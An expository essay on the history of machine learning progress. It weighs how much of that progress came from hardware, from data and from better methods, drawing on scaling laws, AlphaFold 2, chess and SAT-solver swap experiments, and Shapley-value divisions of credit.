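A rectified linear unit outputs max(0, x), so it passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the activation function no longer shrinks the signal along any path of active units, although the weights still affect it.

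In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) found that rectifiers made fewer errors than tanh on all four image datasets they tested when training started from random weights. On pictures of toys against cluttered backgrounds, the error was 16.4 per cent with rectifiers and 19.3 per cent with tanh. They also tried Hinton's approach of first training each layer on unlabelled data. With rectifiers, this made almost no difference on the two largest datasets, though it still helped with ordinary handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The Nobel Committee credits Hinton's procedure with reviving the field, but within five years researchers with enough labelled data could often do without it. Its lasting contribution may have been to persuade people that they could train deep networks.

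Krizhevsky used rectifiers in his 2012 network. In a smaller test, he and his colleagues found that a network with rectifiers reached a given training error six times as fast as one with tanh. If the price of computing halves every two years, cheaper hardware would have taken about five years to save as much.

Residual connections solved the problem of deeper networks training worse than shallower ones. People often describe them as a cure for vanishing gradients, which is a different problem. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained ordinary networks with 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The deeper network got 28.5 per cent of the pictures wrong, compared with 27.9 per cent for the shallower one, and it also did worse on the pictures it had trained on. The 34-layer network could have matched the 18-layer one by copying its layers and having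 the rest pass their input through unchanged, but training failed to find that solution.

He and colleagues made it easy to find by adding a shortcut around every two layers, so that each block computes

y = F(x) + x

If the block has nothing useful to add, training only has to push F towards zero. Shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0 per cent, with no extra parameters and almost no extra computing. The team thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to have caused the ordinary networks' failure, because those networks already used batch normalization, a 2015 technique that rescales the signals inside a network, and their gradients looked healthy. The team could not explain the failure, so researchers can evidently have a working method before they understand why it works.

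### What the scaling laws told developers

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When a model had enough data and training, its loss followed the formula

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5 per cent, whether the model is small or large. Ten times as much training compute, well spent, cuts it by about 11 per cent. The shape of the network mattered much less. A model with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of one with 48 narrower layers.

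Developers had to decide whether a small reduction in loss was worth a very large bill, but they could now estimate the reduction from cheap experiments before paying for an expensive one. Several members of the team also worked on GPT-3, which OpenAI announced a few months later. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the experiments.

The 2020 study gave bad advice about how to use more compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*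 and concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2.

They tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had used the same training compute but had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also needed much less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

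Their formula for the loss shows where Gopher's budget went wrong:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term comes from having too few parameters, and the third from having too little text. With the team's fitted constants, the second term for Gopher is about 0.05 and the third is 0.25, so extra text would have helped far more than extra parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found faults in this fit. Its corrected constants reduce the third term to about 0.13 but support the same advice.

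Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier mistake to two things. Most of the 2020 models were very small, and every run used the same schedule for gradually reducing the size of the weight adjustments, which made shorter runs look worse than necessary. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that switching to the corrected advice cut the compute needed for a given result 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets. An equal saving from cheaper hardware would have taken almost four years.

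Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the best ratio is nearly the same for every budget because α and β, the scaling exponents for model size and data, are almost equal. But the rule minimises only training cost. A developer who expects many users may save money overall by training a smaller model on more text, because it will be cheaper to run.

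### Disbelief

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, introduced in the late 1950s, had a single layer of adjustable weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines could not do certain simple tasks. A well-known example is outputting 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must output 1 when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. Because t is not negative, their sum also exceeds t, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

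Minsky and Papert knew that one more layer solves the problem. They expected the extension to several layers to be "sterile", but they presented this as an intuition for others to test, and few people tested it. But their book may deserve less blame than it usually gets. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, argued in 1996 that interest was already falling before the book appeared.

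Neural networks were already out of favour when Hinton began his career in the 1970s. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that he had trouble finding an academic home and worked at four institutions between 1976 and 1986. Interest revived after the backpropagation paper but faded again when networks did badly on larger images. The newsletter's author took a computer science course at Princeton in 2008 and came away thinking neural networks were a backwater. Li, who was working on ImageNet in the same building, later wrote that most of her colleagues saw neural networks as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

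Most of this disbelief in neural networks was reasonable, because other methods did better on the computers and data of the time. It was a separate cause of delay only where somebody could easily have corrected it and nobody did. For ImageNet, any such delay was short. The contest, the graphics cards Krizhevsky used and rectifiers were all available by the end of 2010. If more people had taken neural networks seriously, one of them might have won the contest in 2011, a year before Krizhevsky did.

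The indirect effect was probably larger. Few students chose the subject and few funders paid for it, so few people were looking for the recipe. Nobody can say how many years this delayed the work, but the shortage of researchers would help explain why so much of the recipe appeared within a few years once interest returned.

### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict the shape from the amino acid sequence. Scores run from 0 to 100 and roughly reflect the share of amino acids the program places correctly. On the hardest group of proteins, DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018 with a median score just under 60. AlphaFold 2, which was largely a new design, scored 87 in 2020.

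The known structures cannot explain this jump. Scientists have deposited them in the public Protein Data Bank since 1971, and the collection grew only from about 140,000 to 170,000 between the two contests. An experiment by Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues suggests that far fewer would have been enough. They trained OpenFold, their open copy of AlphaFold 2, on random subsets of the data. With 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the total, it was about as accurate in the first stage of training as with all of them. The Protein Data Bank passed 10,000 structures around 1999, though the early ones were less varied.

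AlphaFold 2 also needs the sequences of related proteins from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a change in the other, so paired changes show which parts are close together. Researchers had known this since the 1990s, but for many proteins they had too few related sequences. Cheap DNA sequencing then supplied billions, many from microbes in soil and seawater. In their 2021 paper in *Nature*, John Jumper and colleagues reported that AlphaFold 2's average score fell by 6.1 points without two large collections of such sequences. That loss is much smaller than the gain since 2018.

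The argument that method was the missing piece is weaker when it comes to computing. DeepMind trained the system for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's third-generation AI chip. This took several thousand times as much arithmetic as training Krizhevsky's network, and would have taken about a century on his two graphics cards. A university group could not have done it in 2012. But by outside estimates, DeepMind had already used at least twenty times as much computing on AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 Go program.

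The method had changed a great deal since 2018, when one network predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids and a separate procedure searched for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 goes from sequences to three-dimensional positions in a single network, so training can use errors in the final shape to correct every earlier step. The network passes information back and forth between the related sequences and a table of all the pairs. It also processes the pairs in triangles, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. DeepMind then had the network predict the shapes of about 350,000 more sequences and trained it again on its high-confidence predictions.

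The method therefore does seem to have come last, but only about three or four years after the other requirements were in place. Before about 2016, almost nobody could have obtained the computing power, and AlphaFold 2's design borrowed from the transformer, which dates from 2017. AlphaFold 2 also differs from the other cases because its technique did not go unused for decades after publication. DeepMind released the program and a large database of predictions in July 2021, about eight months after the contest, and biologists began using them at once.

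### The Bitter Lesson and a reply

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argues that researchers have repeatedly overrated their own insight. Building their knowledge of a subject into a program helps at first, but then progress slows and a more general method that can use more computing overtakes it. In a US government speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, for instance, methods that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. Sutton describes similar cases in chess, Go and computer vision, and attributes the pattern to the falling price of computing.

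In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later that human ingenuity had only moved to designing the network, choosing how to train it and labelling the data. Convolutional networks do well at classifying pictures partly because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks also wanted to count all the resources these systems use. He noted that self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computing while a human brain uses 20, and warned that progress in chips was slowing.

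Later work on vision gave both Sutton and Brooks some support. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google published the vision transformer, which leaves out most of the knowledge about images that convolutional networks build in. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but better when trained on about 300 million. Sutton was right that the built-in knowledge would stop being an advantage, although doing without it took a lot of resources, as Brooks had warned. Brooks's warning about chips has proved less accurate, because chips for AI have continued to improve quickly.

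Sutton's essay supports the hardware explanation less than people often assume. Deep Blue, his chess example, also relied on built-in chess knowledge. And he writes that the speech researchers succeeded once computing was plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use", and finding that means took insight. The insights he advises looking for are methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper. Such methods look unimpressive while computing is expensive, which helps explain why people overlook them.

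### Which insights had to wait for hardware

A defender of the hardware explanation could accept all of this and still object that researchers found these insights only once computers were fast enough to run the experiments. If so, the price of computing was the underlying cause of the delay.

A rough calculation can test this objection. The table gives estimates of how long four experiments would have taken on older machines. The estimates are based on a million useful operations a second for a workstation of the late 1980s, 500 million for a personal computer of 2000, and a trillion for Krizhevsky's two graphics cards. They leave out memory limits.

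| Experiment | Operations | Late-1980s workstation | Personal computer, 2000 | Two graphics cards, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how the signal shrinks before training, with 300 pictures | 9 billion | 2.5 hours | 18 seconds | Under a second |
| Train one of Glorot and Bengio's networks on the shapes | 1.5 × 10^15 | 48 years | 5 weeks | 25 minutes |
| Train an ordinary 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, as He and colleagues did | 6 × 10^15 | 190 years | 5 months | Under 2 hours |
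| Train the largest model in the 2020 scaling study | 1.2 × 10^21 | 38 million years | 76,000 years | 38 years |

The objection fails for the first experiment, because anyone with a workstation could have measured the shrinking signal around 1990. Hochreiter analysed the problem mathematically in 1991.

The objection explains why better starting weights and rectifiers were delayed until about 2000, but not why they took another ten years. A single run would have taken five weeks, and a study needs dozens, but a laboratory with twenty computers could have finished in a few months, or sooner with smaller networks. Graphics chips made such work far easier, but they were not essential, since Hinton's group did its 2006 work on ordinary processors. Ciresan's record with plain backpropagation showed that enough speed could make up for an old training method, at least on digits.

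Residual connections are a mixed case. A research group could have afforded the CIFAR-10 experiment by about 2009, but the deep networks in it would barely have started learning without better starting weights and batch normalization. Residual connections depended on these earlier insights, which fits Sandberg's argument that some discoveries have to come one after another.

The objection is strongest for the scaling laws. No small laboratory could have run those experiments in 2012, and extrapolating from tiny models is risky, as the mistake of 2020 showed. But less expensive experiments had given hints. In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained simple programs to choose between easily confused words such as "then" and "than". Accuracy was still rising when the training text reached a billion words. This was a reason to try larger experiments, though nobody could have predicted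 from it what a language model with 175 billion parameters would do.

The lack of cheap hardware explains most of the delay in learning about scale, but less of the delay in finding the recipe. With the computers they had, people could perhaps have found the recipe ten years earlier. Deployment would still not have come ten years earlier, because the photographs and the computing power to use them were missing.

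### Are new ideas the limit again?

Some prominent researchers think AI has again reached a point where more computing will not be enough. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who had helped Krizhevsky win the 2012 contest and later co-founded OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks an age of research has returned, "just with big computers". His main reason is that models generalise far worse than people. He added that researchers had made earlier breakthroughs on modest hardware, with two graphics chips for the 2012 network and no more than 64 for the original transformer.

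Sutton had told Patel two months earlier that language models were a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs to develop systems that learn to predict the physical world. He and Sutskever, who now runs his own research company, have a commercial interest in the claim that the largest AI companies are on the wrong track.

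The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, a set of visual puzzles, was a fairly direct test of such claims. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2025 and argued that scaling up existing systems would not be enough to solve it. The best AI systems scored only a few per cent at the time, although ordinary people could solve the puzzles. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6 per cent.

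That result counts against anyone who expected the puzzles to stay hard for AI for years. It is less clear whether it shows that new ideas are unnecessary. Deep Think is a reasoning model, and developers had only recently learned how to train such models to work through a problem at length, so its result could be credited to either a new idea or more computing. A puzzle score also provides little evidence about Sutskever's complaint, which concerns how much practice a model needs before it can do something a person picks up quickly. A better test would give a model and a person the same unfamiliar job with the same few examples, and compare how fast they improve.

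## Experiments and estimates that separate hardware, data and method

Almost every comparison between an old AI system and a new one is hard to interpret because, as with Deep Think's puzzle score, the methods and the computing power changed together. With older software, researchers can separate the two effects by running an old program on a new computer, or a new program on an old one.

### The 1989 digit reader with modern methods

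In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, rebuilt the network that LeCun's team had trained to read postal digits. He could not get the original images, so he used the same number of digits from a later collection, shrunk to the same 16 by 16 pixels. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper leaves out. His copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

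Karpathy then retrained the network with methods developed since 1989, without making it larger. He also tried training it on about seven times as many pictures. The table shows how many test digits each version misread.

| | 7,291 training pictures | 50,000 training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

Modern methods prevented 50 errors when the network had the small collection of pictures and 30 when it had the large one. The larger collection prevented 28 errors with the old methods and 8 with the modern ones. Each improvement is credited with more when it is added first, because there are more errors left to prevent.

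One way to divide the credit is to average each factor's contribution over both orders. Method then gets (50 + 30)/2 = 40 of the 58 eliminated errors, and data gets (28 + 8)/2 = 18. This average is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it for dividing a coalition's winnings among its members.

The split between data and method depends on what counts as a method. Karpathy's first change, a different way of scoring the network's answers during training, raised the number of test errors slightly, to 87. A newer procedure for adjusting the weights reduced it to 72. Shifting the training pictures by up to one pixel cut it to 43, and rectifiers combined with dropout, which switches off random units during training, cut it to 32. The biggest gain came from the shifts, which make new training pictures out of old ones. If they count as data, method deserves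 much less of the credit.

Training on more data would also have required more computing. The original training made 23 passes through 7,291 pictures, or about 168,000 presentations, and took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop did it in 90 seconds. For the larger collection, he made 100 passes through 50,000 pictures. Those five million presentations, about 30 times as many as in the original training, would have taken the 1989 workstation roughly 90 days. The modern methods needed 80 passes through the small collection, which would have taken the same workstation about ten days.

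LeCun's team could have waited ten days for a run, but probably not three months, since it would have needed many runs. The experiment therefore separates method from data fairly well, but not data from hardware. If nobody in 1989 would have waited more than two weeks, the larger dataset was useless without a faster computer. In that case, averaging over the six orders in which method, data and the computer could arrive gives method credit for 43 of the 58 errors removed, and data and the computer about 7 each. Data's share falls by more than half, although Karpathy's results are unchanged.

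A faster computer alone would only have produced the same 82 errors sooner, and Karpathy found that training the old version for longer barely helped. He concluded that someone who took all the modern methods back to 1989 would soon have been limited by the computer, because further large gains required a bigger network. Many later inventions, such as residual connections, are useful only in networks much larger than this one.

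### Chess programs on old computers

Chess suits such tests because the Elo rating measures a program's strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 per cent. Garry Kasparov's rating was about 2850 when Deep Blue beat him in 1997.

In 2020 Hippke, who posts on the forum LessWrong, asked how slow a computer running a modern program could be and still play that well. He used Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 that does not use a neural network. He limited how many positions it could examine, had it play 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and older programs, and converted the limits into the speeds of old processors. He estimated that it needed 68 million instructions a second to play at Kasparov's level. A desktop computer with a 100 MHz Intel 486 chip, on sale in 1994, could do about 70 million.

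If Hippke is right, an ordinary desktop could have matched Kasparov three years before IBM did it with 480 special chips. Computers of the 1990s could do far more than the programs of the day achieved with them. Hippke estimated this hardware overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing.

He simulated a 486 instead of running Stockfish on a real one, and he allowed it a gigabyte of memory, which hardly any such machine had. In a follow-up post from 2021, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, he reports that the amount of memory changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. Slow access to memory matters more. Benchmarks suggest that an old processor examined fewer than half as many positions per instruction as a modern one, which would shorten the overhang by about 18 months.

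A more basic objection is that programmers in 1994 could have run the finished Stockfish program but could not have developed it in the same way. The Stockfish project tests proposed changes by having versions play each other thousands of times on volunteers' computers. The overhang shows what 1994 computers could have done with knowledge from 2016, not how soon programmers could have acquired that knowledge.

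The result also complicates Sandberg's test, which takes hardware to be the last missing part if the first working systems have little computing power to spare. Deep Blue had little to spare. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, then fell. Yet by Hippke's estimate there was a large overhang at the same time. An overhang can't be seen until someone finds the better method, so in 1997 Sandberg's test would have identified hardware as the last missing part.

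Newer methods can perform worse than older ones on old machines. Leela Chess Zero, which chooses its moves with a neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on an old processor.

### An old chess program on a new computer

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked Hippke for the opposite experiment. Hippke chose Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, and played it against a recent Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so faster hardware was not enough to close the gap. The result doesn't show how large the gap was, because Elo ratings can't be calculated from losses alone.

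He estimated hardware's share of the progress by comparing the 2013 and 2021 versions of the chess program Stockfish. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Better code therefore contributed five doublings and better hardware three, so hardware's share was 3/8, or about 38 per cent.

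Hippke estimates that hardware accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the improvement. An eightfold increase in speed raised the older version's rating by 189 points, and he divided this by the gap between the two versions, which is 379 points on one rating list and 631 on another. But those lists compare the versions at equal speed, so the whole gap is due to software, and the total improvement should also include the 189 points. If the two gains add, hardware's share falls to between 23 and 33 per cent. He tested only fast games, with 30 seconds or less per side, and results might differ in longer games.

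Hardware looks more important over a longer period. The chess program Rebel 6 had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 would have scored about 2850 on a machine of that class, and it scores about 3400 on a modern one. Upgrading the program first adds 435 points, and then upgrading the computer adds 550, though the ratings do not all come from the same list. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites a chess study by Tom Adamczewski that held processor speed fixed and found hardware about twice as important as software.

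### Logic puzzles with all four combinations

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran the most complete swap in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with many variables and determines whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs, among other things.

The team tested six solvers, three from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. It ran each one on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III chip and on a 2019 server, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The table gives the average number of problems solved out of 200.

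| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New hardware alone let the solvers finish 27 more problems, and new software alone 41 more. Together they added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Each improvement made the other more valuable, unlike in Karpathy's experiment, where the two improvements overlapped in the errors they removed. If each improvement's gain is averaged over the two possible orders of adding them, software accounts for 76 of the extra problems and hardware for 62.

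This nearly equal split depends on how one scores the teams. If a problem counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers finishes it, old solvers on the new computer and new solvers on the old computer both solve 124 problems. The average also combines very different results for individual solvers. With twenty years of better hardware, Grasp, the oldest, went from solving 73 problems to 76, while a 2003 solver called siege went from 37 to 93.

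MapleSAT, which won the 2019 solver competition, solved only 77 problems on the old computer, hardly more than Grasp. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its programmers had tuned it closely to modern machines. They acknowledge that a different set of problems could produce a different result. They had to choose problems that the old solvers had some chance of finishing, and both computers ran modern operating systems, which may have helped the old programs.

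The balance between hardware and methods varies across other kinds of computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) surveys earlier work, including a comparison of programs for linear programming, which airlines and factories use for planning. Between about 2001 and 2020, better methods made these programs 9 times as fast, and better hardware made them 20 times as fast. For a harder version, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, methods contributed a factor of 50. But a study of more than 100 families of algorithms, cited in both surveys, found that around half had improved little or not at all. People run swap experiments on problems where they know the software has improved, so the results probably overstate how much methods matter in general.

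### What a regression can attribute to computing

Most old systems have never been rebuilt, so researchers also work from published results. Thompson and colleagues collected records from five fields and compared each system's performance with the computing power it used. They conclude that computing power explains 49 to 94 per cent of the variation in performance.

| Field | Effect of ten times as much computing | Variation explained by computing |
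|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 more Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 more Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasts | Temperature error about 0.3°F smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

The last column gives the R² of a regression on the logarithm of computing power alone, which measures how closely a straight line fits the results. An R² of 88 per cent means that the programs' ratings lie near that line, not that better hardware produced 88 per cent of the improvement.

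In a made-up example, faster computers add 20 points to the best chess program's rating every year, and better code adds another 20. Because ratings and computing power rise together, a regression on computing power explains 100 per cent of the variation in ratings, although half of the improvement came from the code.

The study measures a chess program's computing power by the number of positions it examines per second. Faster code also increases that number, so some of the programmers' improvements count as computing. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their shares include the changes in method needed to use more computing.

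Their result and Hippke's are therefore compatible. They also cover different periods. The study runs from a 1957 program to 2019, during which computing power rose by a factor of about 10^8. Hippke found a software gain of at most 10^3, mostly from the later part of that period. If the software gain was 10^3, hardware accounts for eight of the eleven factors of ten, or 73 per cent. Software also improved before the 1990s, and counting that improvement would lower hardware's share.

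Direct tests suggest that greater computing power caused much of the improvement. Deep Blue's engineers expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 points, close to the regression's estimate of 242. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, while their computing power grew tenfold about every seven years. At 200 points per tenfold increase, that growth would account for 28 points a year, or about three-quarters of the total gain.

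Thompson and colleagues use similar evidence to defend their causal language. US weather forecasters test whether a model does better when it runs for longer, and use the results to justify buying a faster computer. Thompson and colleagues also argue that oil companies would hardly have spent so much on supercomputers if they hadn't helped. Both arguments show that extra computing is useful, but not how much of the past improvement would have happened without it.

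The evidence is weakest for protein folding. Of about 200 papers from the CASP contests, only five contained enough information to estimate the computing used, and two of those described AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2. The two systems differed in design as well as in computing, so five data points cannot show which mattered more. For oil, the team left out three of the four companies it had planned to study because their records were too few or too unreliable.

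### Dividing up progress on ImageNet

Erdil and Besiroglu included time in their regression as well as computing and data, to give better methods a separate effect. Roughly, they assumed that a vision model's error rate follows

error ≈ A/C^α + B/D^β

where C is the training compute, D is the number of training pictures, and A and B can shrink from year to year. If a 2018 network makes fewer errors than a 2012 network would have made with the same computing and pictures, the difference counts as better methods.

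They then calculated Shapley values, as in the digit example, by letting the three inputs improve in every possible order. From Krizhevsky's 2012 network to ResNet-50, one of the first networks with residual connections, methods account for 65 per cent of the improvement and computing for 35 per cent. Data accounts for none of it because both networks trained on the same pictures. From Krizhevsky's network to a large vision transformer, methods and computing account for about 44 per cent each and data for 12 per cent. For the field as a whole, Epoch AI gives rounded shares of 45 per cent for computing, 45 per cent for methods and 10 per cent for data.

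This is better than attributing everything that rose along with computing to computing itself, but "methods" now includes everything else that improved over time. If better hardware later let people do more trial runs and so choose better settings, the regression attributes that gain to method. It also can't attribute gains from cleaner labels or better-chosen pictures to data, because it counts only the number of pictures.

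### Compute-equivalent gain

Accuracy percentages are hard to compare across tests, so many researchers measure a new method by how much computing it saves. A method that matches the old one with a tenth of the training compute has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 10. The gain is f(C) if training with the new method for C/f(C) operations does as well as training with the old method for C operations.

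In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained 15 published vision models. They found that by 2019 the best model could match the accuracy of Krizhevsky's 2012 network with 1/44 of the computing used to train it.

Erdil and Besiroglu object that the figure depends on the choice of target. Older networks can reach an easy target with a little more computing, so the gain from newer ones looks small. If the target is hard enough, an old network may never reach it however long it trains, and in that case the gain is unlimited. They calculate that the choice of target could change the estimated speed of progress about tenfold.

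Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to language models from 2012 to 2023. They gathered results for 231 models from about 200 papers and some tests of their own. The models predict text from Wikipedia or a collection of news articles. Ho and colleagues treated better methods as equivalent to extra parameters and training text. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so if each effectively doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

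Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, the central estimate implies a gain of about 20,000-fold, but the gain would be only 380-fold at 14 months and 17 million-fold at 5 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts Ho and colleagues' total for the period at 22,000-fold, and the growth in the computing that developers used at about 10 million-fold. On these figures, methods contributed 4.3 factors of ten and computing contributed 7, so methods account for 38 per cent of the combined gain measured this way.

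These estimates come from models that developers chose to train. Large budgets and good methods tend to go together, so a regression may attribute an effect of scale to time. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could lower the estimated gain by about a factor of ten.

### Gains that grow with the budget

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published in November 2025 and since revised, Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for individual improvements that might together account for the factor of 22,000. They first ran ablations on a small modern transformer, replacing one component at a time with an older version. The components were the activation function, the method of encoding word order, the rescaling of signals, the schedule for reducing the size of weight adjustments, and the procedure for making those adjustments.

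Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two, and together they saved less than a factor of ten. The gains also overlapped. A modern transformer measured 7.9 times as efficient as the older design it replaced, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time. It would have been 21.7 times as efficient if the separate gains had multiplied. Even with generous estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total gain at this scale was about 76-fold.

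The explanation they propose for the missing gains is that some methods save more as budgets grow. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and fitted a curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a transformer with its early components. A larger exponent means the loss falls faster as the computing budget grows, so the transformer's advantage widens. With these exponents, ten times as much computing roughly doubles it. The table shows the advantage implied by the fitted curves.

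| Operations used to train the transformer | Computing an LSTM needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14 times as much |
| 10^17 | 29 times as much |
| 10^20 | About 280 times as much |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | About 1,400 times as much |

The last row corresponds to the budget the paper uses for 2023. The paper's own figure, from unrounded numbers, is 1,309. This is the product of 352 for the move from LSTMs to transformers and 3.7 for the corrected balance between parameters and training text. All other improvements contribute a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, the team calculates shares from their logarithms, so the two changes that depend on scale account for ln(1,309)/ln(3,360), or 88 per cent.

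These two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain the team could reconstruct and 72 per cent of the whole 22,000-fold estimate. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. It could come from better data, many small improvements that nobody tested, or errors in either estimate.

The bigger weakness is the extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and training it took about 2 × 10^17 operations by the usual formula. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times as large. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, so no experiment covered the last two rows of the table.

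Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such a long extrapolation. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent either way, but kept the measured results at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. A less cautious way of changing the gap gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million. The two main changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is more reliable than the figure of 3,360. However, the conclusion depends on the LSTMs having been trained well. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and similar work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

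Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their regression in which the exponents could change, and these fitted the historical data almost as well as the version they chose. The published results alone therefore could not show whether methods improved steadily or a few of them became more valuable as budgets grew.

The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment found a larger saving from newer text collections than from newer recipes, which makes it harder to dismiss the role of data. Its oldest recipe was GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the experiment left out the switch to transformers, the largest change in the Gundlach team's account. The small gain from recipes fits the team's claim that improvements since that switch have been modest. The revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* acknowledges that newer text collections could matter more than the paper had assumed.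 It also cites a 2026 note by J. Tillman when discussing the possibility that recent improvements, such as reinforcement learning, depend on scale too.

If the Gundlach team is right, progress cannot be divided into independent shares for method and hardware. By 2023 the transformer was saving developers far more computing than it had at first, largely because they had more computing to use it with. Even if nobody invents anything, a series of ever larger transformers appears to become about 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but does not improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A historian could credit the growing advantage to method, because it needed the transformer, or to hardware, because only the amount of computing had changed.

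When a method's advantage grows with scale, a researcher testing it on a small computer may find that it does no better than the old method and drop it. Expensive computing can delay insight in this way, but only for methods of this kind. The better starting weights that Glorot and Bengio described, by contrast, already helped in small networks.

### What a share can mean

In the SAT experiment, new hardware solved 27 extra problems when it was added before the new software and 97 when it was added after. Its share of the total gain of 138 problems was therefore 20 or 70 per cent, depending on the order, and the average is 45 per cent. The same four measurements could also be reported as a gain of 27 problems from hardware, 41 from software and 70 from combining the two.

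The share of progress credited to hardware also depends on the unit of measurement. In linear programming, a 9-fold gain from methods and a 20-fold gain from hardware cut a 180-hour calculation to one hour. Measured in hours, hardware saved 171 and methods 8 if hardware improved first, but methods saved 160 and hardware 19 if methods improved first. Measured in logarithms, hardware's share is 58 per cent in either order. Logarithms remove the effect of order only when each improvement gives the same proportional gain whatever else has changed, which is not the case for language models.

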